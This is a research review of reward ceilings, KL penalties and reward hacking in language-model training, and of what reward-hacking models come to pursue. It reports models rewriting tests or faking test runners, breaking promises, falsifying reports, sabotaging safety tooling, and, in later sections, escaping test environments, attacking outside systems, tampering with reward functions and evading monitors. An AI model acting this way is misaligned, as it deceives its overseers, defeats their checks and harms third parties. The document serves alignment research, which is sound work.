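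A reward ceiling best restrains an agent that seeks reward, because it limits the thing the agent wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's unintended preferences that take little to satisfy, so that the AI doesn't have to get around its developers to fulfil them. It compares these preferences to hunger, which is now relatively cheap to satisfy.

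The ceiling must apply to the total reward the agent cares about. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* distinguishes models that want reward only in the current episode from those that want it for a larger "self", such as every model with the same weights. A ceiling of 1 per episode would satisfy the first kind, but the second could still increase its total reward by obtaining more episodes.

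An announcement can also mislead the experimenter, because a model that aims only to help its user might stop at 80 tests if it takes the new ceiling as a sign of what the user wants. To distinguish this from reward-seeking, the grader has to reward something different from what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach.

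Telling a reward-seeker from a schemer is harder, because both respond to the ceiling while they think their scores matter. Redwood Research suggests an "honest test", in which developers give a model real control over its own training inside a sealed system and tell it that they have done so. A model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if the developers then decide not to use it. A schemer would hold back to protect its future. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who train against bad results may teach it not to believe such offers.

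## Do ceilings and penalties stop over-optimisation in training?

Supporters of reward ceilings and supporters of a trusted base policy both predict that, with the right limit, true quality should rise during training and then level off. People who think no fixed reward is enough expect the limit only to delay a decline. The obvious test is to train a model for a long time and measure its true quality along the way, usually with a substitute for the true reward, such as a larger reward model or a stronger judge.

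### The curve of over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gold reward, measured from the base policy's average, closely followed these curves:

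- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is no longer the strength of a KL penalty. A larger α makes the curve rise more steeply, and a larger β makes it peak earlier and lower. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000. It predicted them well, which is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

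Both curves keep falling after they peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to the base policy's level at four times the KL divergence of its peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to that level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

Larger reward models delayed the decline. Under reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly with size. If α is 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 nats to 20.1 nats and the gold reward at the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79. The gold reward still falls after the peak. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

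The result for KL penalties is less encouraging. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty raised the proxy reward the policy reached at a given distance from the base policy, but not the gold reward, so it worked like stopping training early. This can still prevent harm, but the designer has to know where to stop. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. PPO, the algorithm they used, also limits how fast the policy changes, even without an explicit penalty.

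They also estimated the effect of regularly retraining the reward model on fresh judgements. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold reward, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 0.69βd. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

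### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods build the KL penalty into the training objective. The formula for the best penalised policy can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(a) = β ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) + a constant.

Here β is again the strength of the penalty. Direct alignment methods use this relationship to train a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The best known is DPO (direct preference optimisation).

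In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the summaries with ones written by people. As the KL budget grew, the models' win rates rose and then fell. With loose budgets, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

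DPO's objective always rewards widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, measured by how far training has changed their probabilities. IPO sets a target for this gap and penalises overshooting it, much like a homeostatic reward. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, which supports the idea that bounding the objective helps. However, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately under all three methods. Small models may do worse because, in direct alignment, the policy is also the reward model, and small reward models did worse in Gao's experiments too.

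DPO tends to make answers longer, so Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model with a correction for length. The model still over-optimised, and they suspect the correction may have made the problem worse.

### Bounded rewards in training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ceilings directly in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, against a learned reward model that picked the better of two answers about 70 per cent of the time. They trained with each method for one epoch, a single pass through the training prompts. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The table gives win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length. A trained model as good as the starting model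 would score 50 per cent.

| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | None | 0.1% |
| Clipped | One standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | Upper limit only | 47.6% |
| Min-max scaling | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
| Centred sigmoid | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

With the unshaped reward, the reward model's scores kept rising as the policy's answers got worse. When a user asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the policy produced a meaningless string of impressive technical words.

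The centred sigmoid compares each answer with a reference answer from the starting model. If the reward model scores the two answers r and r_ref, the training reward is

1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref)).

The reward is also the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Raising an answer's score from level with the reference to one point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from four points above to five adds only 0.01. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to make its first improvements but little incentive to reach extreme scores.

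Clipping also limits the reward at any given moment, but its limits move. Suppose the ceiling is one standard deviation above the mean score. If the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, scores above 3 earn no extra reward. If training then raises the mean to 6 and the standard deviation stays the same, the ceiling rises to 7. This is probably why clipping failed, since a ceiling that rises with the policy's scores never removes the incentive to score higher. Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores seen so far, which also change. But the reward stays between 0 and 1, so each new high or low reduces the reward for an extra point. If the range of scores doubles from 10 points to 20, an extra point adds 0.05 to the reward instead of 0.1.

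Fu and colleagues capped the raw reward at several fixed levels and found that lower caps reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the proxy reward and improving the win rate. This is consistent with Gao's result, because a penalty that works like early stopping will help any run that would otherwise go past its peak.

Fixed limits still have to be set at the right level. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid centred three points above the reference. It gave little reward for early improvements, and reward hacking appeared later in training. This may be because the shifted sigmoid offers most of its reward where the reward model is least reliable. In a separate check, the reward model's estimated preferences matched the judge's until they reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. More than 99 per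 cent of the shifted sigmoid's reward lies beyond that point.

### Why the gain depends on the algorithm

Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to PPO's critic, which predicts future reward. The critic learns by reducing its squared error, and very large rewards make accurate prediction harder. Poor predictions produce unstable estimates of how good each action was, which lead to overly large policy changes. With the sigmoid, the critic's error was smaller and steadier during training.

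They also prove an upper limit on the variance of the returns the critic has to predict, but at the discount factor they used in their experiments (0.999), the limit is one million, which is so high that the proof adds little. The measured errors are better evidence.

If this explanation is right, a sigmoid should help less with GRPO, which has no critic. GRPO also normalises rewards, which restores small differences between them and could weaken the sigmoid's effect. Fu and colleagues got mixed results with GRPO. When they trained Llama3.1-8B, the win rate under the unshaped reward fell from about 68 per cent to 52 per cent while the proxy reward kept rising. The sigmoid run also over-optimised, but less severely, and ended at about 62 per cent. DPO reached about 74 per cent. With Qwen3-4B-Base, neither GRPO run collapsed, and the unshaped reward did slightly better, at 84 per cent compared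 with 81.

The critic explanation also suggests that bounded rewards prevent some failures that are not over-optimisation. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-9B with PPO and the unshaped reward, the proxy reward rose at first while quality fell, which is over-optimisation. Later the proxy reward also collapsed, and the win rate fell to zero. A policy that gets worse by both measures is no longer exploiting the proxy, so unstable training is the more likely cause. The Llama3.1-8B result under GRPO is a cleaner test of a ceiling. In that test, the sigmoid reduced the decline but did not stop it.

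Results from longer training also support a cautious interpretation. In a second epoch, the win rate fell under min-max scaling but stayed fairly steady under the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues describe the sigmoid as delaying reward hacking and giving developers more time to stop training. The sigmoid made little difference to the quality of the best version of the model saved during training.

The KL bound for capped rewards can't explain the sigmoid's success. The main experiments used a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.005, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound would allow training to make an action up to e^200 times as likely as before.

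All these win rates come from judge models, which can make mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 200 comparisons from a different experiment, in which GPT-5-nano was the judge. Their win rates for the policy were 70.0 and 71.5 per cent, close to the judge's 68.5, and each researcher agreed with the judge on about three-quarters of the comparisons. This supports the judge's overall win rate for a successful sigmoid run, but the researchers didn't make the same check on the failed runs or on DeepSeek-V3.

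### How much a limit on distance guarantees

A guarantee that didn't depend on the training algorithm would make these results easier to trust. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, derives a "reach bound", which limits how far the proxy can overrate a policy according to how far the policy can move from the base policy. The general version assumes that someone already knows the largest possible error at each distance. A simpler version needs only the range of the errors. Let M be the difference between the largest and smallest values of proxy reward minus true reward. The amount by which the proxy overrates the policy on average can then change by at most

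M × √(KL/2).

For the coding agent, M is 2, because the proxy scores the honest fixes correctly and overrates rewritten tests by 2. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the policy is 0.47 nats from the base policy. The bound is then that the average overrating increases by at most 0.97, and the actual increase is 0.06.

The bound is useless at distances of 2 nats or more, because the limit it sets is then at least M, and no policy can change the average error by more than M anyway. Reinforcement learning often moves language models much further than this, to about 10 nats in OpenAI's work on summarisation.

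Wahi illustrates the argument with exact calculations for a system that has only five possible outputs, and ran no new experiments on language models. The calculations use two proxies, both bounded between 0 and 1. One overrates two rare outputs, and the other overrates the most common output. The base policy's true reward is 0.31.

With the first proxy, the KL-penalised policy's true reward rises to 0.67 as the penalty weakens, then falls to 0.40. Best-of-n sampling reaches 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. Optimising the second proxy lowers true reward from the start. This proxy gives the common, worthless output a score of 0.9. The base policy already produces that output half the time, so a policy that always produces it is only 0.69 nats away. Staying close to a base policy offers little protection if the proxy overrates something the base policy already does often.

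Like Gao and colleagues, Wahi warns against comparing methods by distance alone, and adds that a small change to a model's prompt can greatly alter its behaviour. In one system he had worked on, an automatic search rewrote a prompt to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of answers whose reasoning satisfied the judge rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the answers were no more precise at identifying defects. A KL penalty during training would not have prevented this, because the search changed the prompt, not the model's weights.

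### Several reward models at once

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the average or the minimum. It works best if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models overrates a certain kind of bad answer one time in ten. All five will overrate the same answer only one time in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if they all make the same errors, which is no better than using a single model.

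Reward models often learn from the same data, so they are likely to share errors. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation but correlated errors persisted. They also tested WARM, which takes less compute than an ensemble because it averages the weights of several reward models to make one. With five models, WARM's win rate was 60.7 per cent after one epoch, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single unshaped reward model, but it fell during the second epoch. Wahi warns that repeatedly optimising against the same panel of judges can find the weaknesses they share, such as a preference for long answers.

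### Automatic checks without a KL penalty

Many developers now train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running tests or comparing a number with the known solution. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), such training often uses little or no KL penalty. For example, DAPO, an open training recipe from 2025, drops the penalty and relies on automatic checks. Designers who drop the penalty give up a restriction on the policy, hoping that the reward is accurate enough to optimise freely.

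These rewards usually have a ceiling already, since an answer earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. As with the coding agent's cap, a wrong answer that passes gets the same reward as a correct one.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studied how a language model learned from a fixed, imperfect automatic check. The reward rose while correctness fell, so the binary reward did not prevent over-optimisation despite its ceiling. A correction based on audits reversed the trend. This fits the view that fresh information about the true reward can prevent over-optimisation when a ceiling can't.

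*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect more precisely, using tasks whose rules a program could check exactly. The researchers built seven flawed checkers, each with a fault at one stage of scoring, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each while the exact checker scored every answer in the background. In every repeated run, training on one overly lenient checker led to a lower true reward than training on the exact one, and the drop was larger with a second lenient checker. The study also found that low ceilings can limit learning, because rewards based only on the final outcome reached their maximum within a few steps and then left the model almost nothing to learn from.

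Stricter checks can remove a particular hack. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model has to find a general rule that explains some examples. If a check only compares the rule's results with the examples, a model can pass by listing the right answers instead of finding a rule. Training with this check led models to do this, but training with a stricter check, which also tested the rule on logically equivalent versions of the task, eliminated the shortcut.

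The number of errors in a check is a poor guide to the harm they cause. *Wrong the Same Way* compared two corrections that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting models differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. Reward hacking increased when the same error appeared across many prompts. All the prompts train the same network, so a trick that works on many of them is reinforced many times. The effect disappeared when each prompt trained a separate copy of the model. A designer with limited time should therefore fix the errors that a single trick can exploit across many prompts, even if other errors are more numerous.

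### Rubrics

Programs can't check whether medical advice is good. For tasks like this, developers often write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and use a judge model to identify which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, so it can't exceed 1.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

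| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising but the panel's scores levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end of training. The medical experiment with the weak judge gave almost the same pattern with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy did not reduce over-optimisation.

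A better judge can't add criteria that the rubric leaves out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with strong verification, a judge using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, whereas judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. About nine-tenths of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should mention. The trained model's answers were longer and mentioned more of these things, but were less concise and less accurate.

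In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a model's performance clearly declined even when its bounded reward was close to the ceiling. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model using GRPO and had a stronger judge score its answers on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. On science questions, the judge's score peaked near step 200 and then fell by 21.5 points by step 600. The training reward averaged 94.8 per cent of the maximum over the last 200 steps. GRPO's normalisation may partly explain the decline.

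Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns reward every time. Dropping about half of the criteria reduced the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4. The peak scores were similar, so the method slowed the decline without preventing it.

### A limit chosen in advance

A developer could use any of these methods safely by stopping training when quality peaks, but would need a way to detect the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a better judge. They sample answers the model writes when shown the rubric, then measure how much less likely the model would be to write them without it. In all four of their main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when quality began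 to fall.

Aouad and colleagues try to set the limit before training starts. In their model, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is now the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds ln M, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. They tested how the gain depends on M by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The formula fitted the highest gold rewards well, but it also shows how slowly data helps. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 doesn't quite double ln M, and raises the predicted gain by only about 40 per cent.

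The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold reward, so this experiment didn't test a budget chosen in advance. They used only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers. They name policy training and human preferences as next steps.

A decisive experiment would set the reward ceiling, KL penalty and stopping rule using a small model, then keep them unchanged while training larger models for much longer. An exact checker that is not used in training could measure the true reward at every step. The comparison should include models trained without any of the limits and models trained without the KL penalty but stopped at the same KL divergence. If the limits work, the true reward should level off in every run. If they only delay over-optimisation, it should peak and then decline in some of the longer runs.

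The experiment would also need to count rare disasters separately, since average quality can rise while disasters become more common. If a model rewrites its tests once in 1,000 tasks, the researchers would have to examine about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

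## What do models trained on flawed rewards come to pursue?

The tests of ceilings and penalties measured how models behaved while a grader scored them. They don't show how the same models would behave under a different grader or without one. A reward ceiling best restrains a model that seeks reward, so whether the limit carries over to the model's behaviour depends on whether the model seeks reward, and on how far it does so outside the graded task.

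Since reward-seekers and helpful models can behave alike in training, researchers have to make the grader and the user want different things.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, set up such a conflict in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour. Turner's tidying robot would not count, because it earns reward without representing where the reward comes from.

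The simplest way to change a model's belief is to write the new belief in the prompt, and this sometimes works. Højmark and colleagues describe a test in which the user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But a capable model may suspect a test. One model sided with users against the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward doing so, so it appeared loyal to users while seeking reward.

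The researchers therefore trained the beliefs into the model, so that it could act on them without seeing them in the prompt. For each belief, they had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in an imaginary world where the belief is true. They then trained the model under study on these documents. The documents describe what the grader or another party prefers, but they never show an AI model acting on that preference, because the trained model might simply copy the behaviour.

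Most of the tests used points of coding style with no right answer. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. If the documents described only the grader's preference for comprehensions, the model might infer that users share it. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. The documents described a fictional European law that required comprehensions, and the model concluded that the leadership must support the law and started using comprehensions.

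To prevent this, each copy of the model learns two opposing preferences. One copy learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions) − rate(users prefer comprehensions),

where each rate is how often that copy uses comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 40 per cent, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour.

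Differences in percentage points are misleading near 0 and 100 per cent, where a rate has little room to move. When averaging over many tests, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent then counts as 0.41, and one from 90 to 99 per cent as 2.4.

They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the largest gaps favoured the party each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already favoured the grader, and training had shifted it towards users without fully reversing this preference. The method therefore gives better evidence of how a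 model has changed than of whom it ultimately serves.

### A growing gap during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three points of style, six pairings of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

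On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gaps between those other parties changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to authorities in general. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but results were mixed on two of the other main sets. Later checkpoints might also remember the documents better, which would enlarge any preference they already had. The researchers examined this and several other explanations, and none accounted for the rise.

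The promise task also gave the most worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. Some copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Others had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each broke its promise and the gaps in log-odds calculated from those rates.

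| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences only by falsifying reports. The gap was small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

Before it learned anything from the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing the task. It had plausibly assumed this about the grader all along. When it came to believe that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly kept its promise, even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished.

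A new belief about the grader was enough to change what the model did, which would not happen if the model had a fixed habit of breaking promises. This resembles how a reward-seeker is predicted to respond when a developer announces a lower reward ceiling. It suggests that a ceiling could restrain such a model, but only while the model believes the ceiling applies.

A schemer and a model that values approval for its own sake would both produce a gap, so the measurement can't distinguish them. The evidence for growth comes from a single training run, and mostly from short, simple programs. Training on the documents may change a model in unintended ways, and models sometimes failed to recall the documents during more complex tasks. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the training didn't implant the belief. A more capable model might also notice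 that someone had implanted it.

Other evidence supports this indirectly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, weakening the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence that such representations affect a model's choices.

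### When hacking becomes more than a habit

Rewarding a model for hacking during training seems to increase its reward-seeking. Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured how strongly each model followed the grader's preference for or against comprehensions, averaging over the three opposing parties.

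| Model | Gap before hacking training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

A narrow habit of editing test files would not explain the increase, because choosing comprehensions has nothing to do with editing tests and the documents never mentioned the models' hacks. So gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something about satisfying graders in general. Kimi K2.5 changed much less, and Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that Kimi K2.5 learned reward-seeking more slowly.

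Other experiments suggest that the result depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used others much more readily, whereas Qwen 3 models did so only when explicitly asked to hack. How harmful the training hacks are may matter less. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that models trained on hacks that would do little harm also hacked much more often on tasks where the harm would be serious.

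### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to cheat might also learn that it is the sort of model that breaks rules. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other kinds. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025 by training models on examples of insecure code, without using rewards. The models began giving malicious advice and saying that AI should enslave people.

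In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. They told a pretrained model about some hacks, then trained it in real programming environments from the company's production training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also developed behaviours it had not been trained to show. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked for help with code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

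Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three countermeasures worked at least partly. One was preventing the hacking. Another was safety training based on human feedback, if it covered varied situations. The Decoder reports that standard training of this kind made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned when it wrote code.

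The remaining countermeasure was to tell the model during training that hacking was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still hacked, but its other misbehaviour fell sharply. Strict warnings against hacking had the opposite effect. The usual explanation is that rewarding a hack teaches the model to defy its instructions only when those instructions forbid the hack. Anthropic says it now uses the technique in training Claude, in case some hacks go undetected.

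The same hacks earned reward under both kinds of prompt, but the prompts differed in how they let the model interpret those hacks. If the result holds generally, two training runs with identical rewards, and therefore the same reward ceiling, can produce models with very different characters.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Anthropic's model and training environments are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) and two GPT-OSS models (20 and 120 billion). The models solved competition programming problems in an environment with three known weaknesses that they could exploit. In one version, the prompt described these hacks and asked the model not to use them. In another, the models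 learned about the hacks beforehand from roughly 70,000 invented documents.

All four models learned to hack in the first version under most training settings. In the second, only the Olmo models did. The researchers then gave the models six tests of wider misconduct. The table shows the Olmo results from the second version. The last column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out a test of whether the model would frame a colleague.

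| Training run | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

Most of the effect comes from one test, on which two runs of the same model differ by as much as 26 points. Misconduct was significantly more common in the larger Olmo model than in a comparison model trained the same way with the hacks disabled. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, because its comparison model had also drifted slightly towards misconduct. Training on documents about hacks could also have an effect by itself, since two of the four models became more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in their models.

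Golechha and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the KL penalty made one model's hacking harder to detect. With a penalty of 0.02, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, the model reasoned openly about the hack and showed more misconduct elsewhere. One possible reason is that reasoning about cheating departs from the base policy over many words, while the hack takes only a few lines, so the penalty discourages the reasoning more.

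Yudelson and Ivanov found even less misconduct. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a wide range of coding tasks, with no KL penalty and without telling the models that hacks existed. Both models still discovered hacks. gpt-oss-120b often wrote that it was going to cheat before it did so. On tasks designed so that no single hack would always work, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

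Both models scored close to zero on the same six tests, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before training. A separate search found no significant differences in character between the original and the trained gpt-oss-120b. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to provoke misalignment by adding stern warnings against hacking to the training prompt. The models obeyed briefly, then went back to hacking, and their behaviour on the misconduct tests hardly changed. The researchers found no mention of the warnings by the models in the transcripts they read.

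The hacking carried over only partly to new tasks. Both trained models exploited unfamiliar tasks more often than the originals, but they typically stopped after trying the first trick they generated. In a maze task, they could have searched the file system for the reward function and found a flaw in it. They seldom searched, but the few times they found the file, they exploited the flaw. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, not a strong drive for reward.

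It is unclear why the experiments disagree. The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on bad examples. The invented documents may have taught the other models to represent reward hacking as a single, disreputable trait. Training on varied tasks may teach a model separate tricks rather than a general identity as a cheat, although Anthropic's environments were probably varied too. Yudelson and Ivanov also accept that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned.

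### Misconduct for the sake of a grader

Anthropic's next experiment, in August 2026, gave a more specific answer about what such a model pursues. Its researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus, the company's line of large models, on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They intended the model to represent what ordinary training might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent hacking.

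The trained model would do serious harm to get a high score. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems that it had described as real, to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function, try to get around safety monitoring and give dangerous advice if that seemed likely to satisfy a grader. Its written reasoning expressed a strong wish to satisfy the grader. Before the hacking training, the model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

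The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would not earn reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. They concluded that it seeks reward within an episode and otherwise behaves as its developers intended.

This could also explain part of Yudelson and Ivanov's result. Most of their tests of character had no obvious score to win, so a model that misbehaves only to score well with a grader would have passed them. But their models made little effort on tasks that did have a score, which suggests those models sought reward less strongly than Anthropic's model did.

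Some of the simulations copied real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI 作弊率测试出炉*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, presents this as a well-known case of reward hacking. Anthropic's researchers tentatively concluded that reward hacking during training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents. Their experiment shows that reward hacking can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in OpenAI's agents.

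As with the coding agent's careful fix, a reward ceiling removes the reason to cheat only if honest work reliably reaches it. This applies even to a model that pursues reward only in the current episode, which seems the best case for a ceiling because it should stop seeking more once it has full marks. A test with an answer key already has a ceiling, and the model broke the rules to reach it.

The good behaviour in tests without a grader is also weaker evidence than it looks. One of the researchers warned that ordinary alignment tests would barely show that anything was wrong with the model. And a model that pursued reward beyond the episode might have a reason to hide that it did.

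### Whether correct rewards are enough

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) tested whether correct rewards would prevent models from learning to hack, using GPT-4o-mini and simple programming problems. Each problem came with a few test cases, one of them wrong, so the model could pass them all only by writing an exception for the wrong one.

The researchers first told the model to pass the tests at any cost, and it hacked 28 per cent of the time. They drew ten answers to each problem, kept only the honest ones and checked many by hand, which left 146 examples. Then they trained the model on these examples without that instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the retrained model hacked significantly more often than the original, even though it had been trained only on honest answers.

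The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the answers. In half of the examples it mentioned the test cases, and in about a third it included an intention to pass them, even though the final code was honest. When the researchers kept the instruction during training, hacking fell. They also trained other OpenAI models on the examples. GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. But for every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

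Alex Turner, who supervised the project, saw the result as support for his view that training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. A commenter pointed out that the experiment shows only that training on written reasoning makes such reasoning more common, which doesn't prove that it strengthens the internal computations that originally produced the text. A comparison with models trained on the answers alone would help show how much the reasoning matters.

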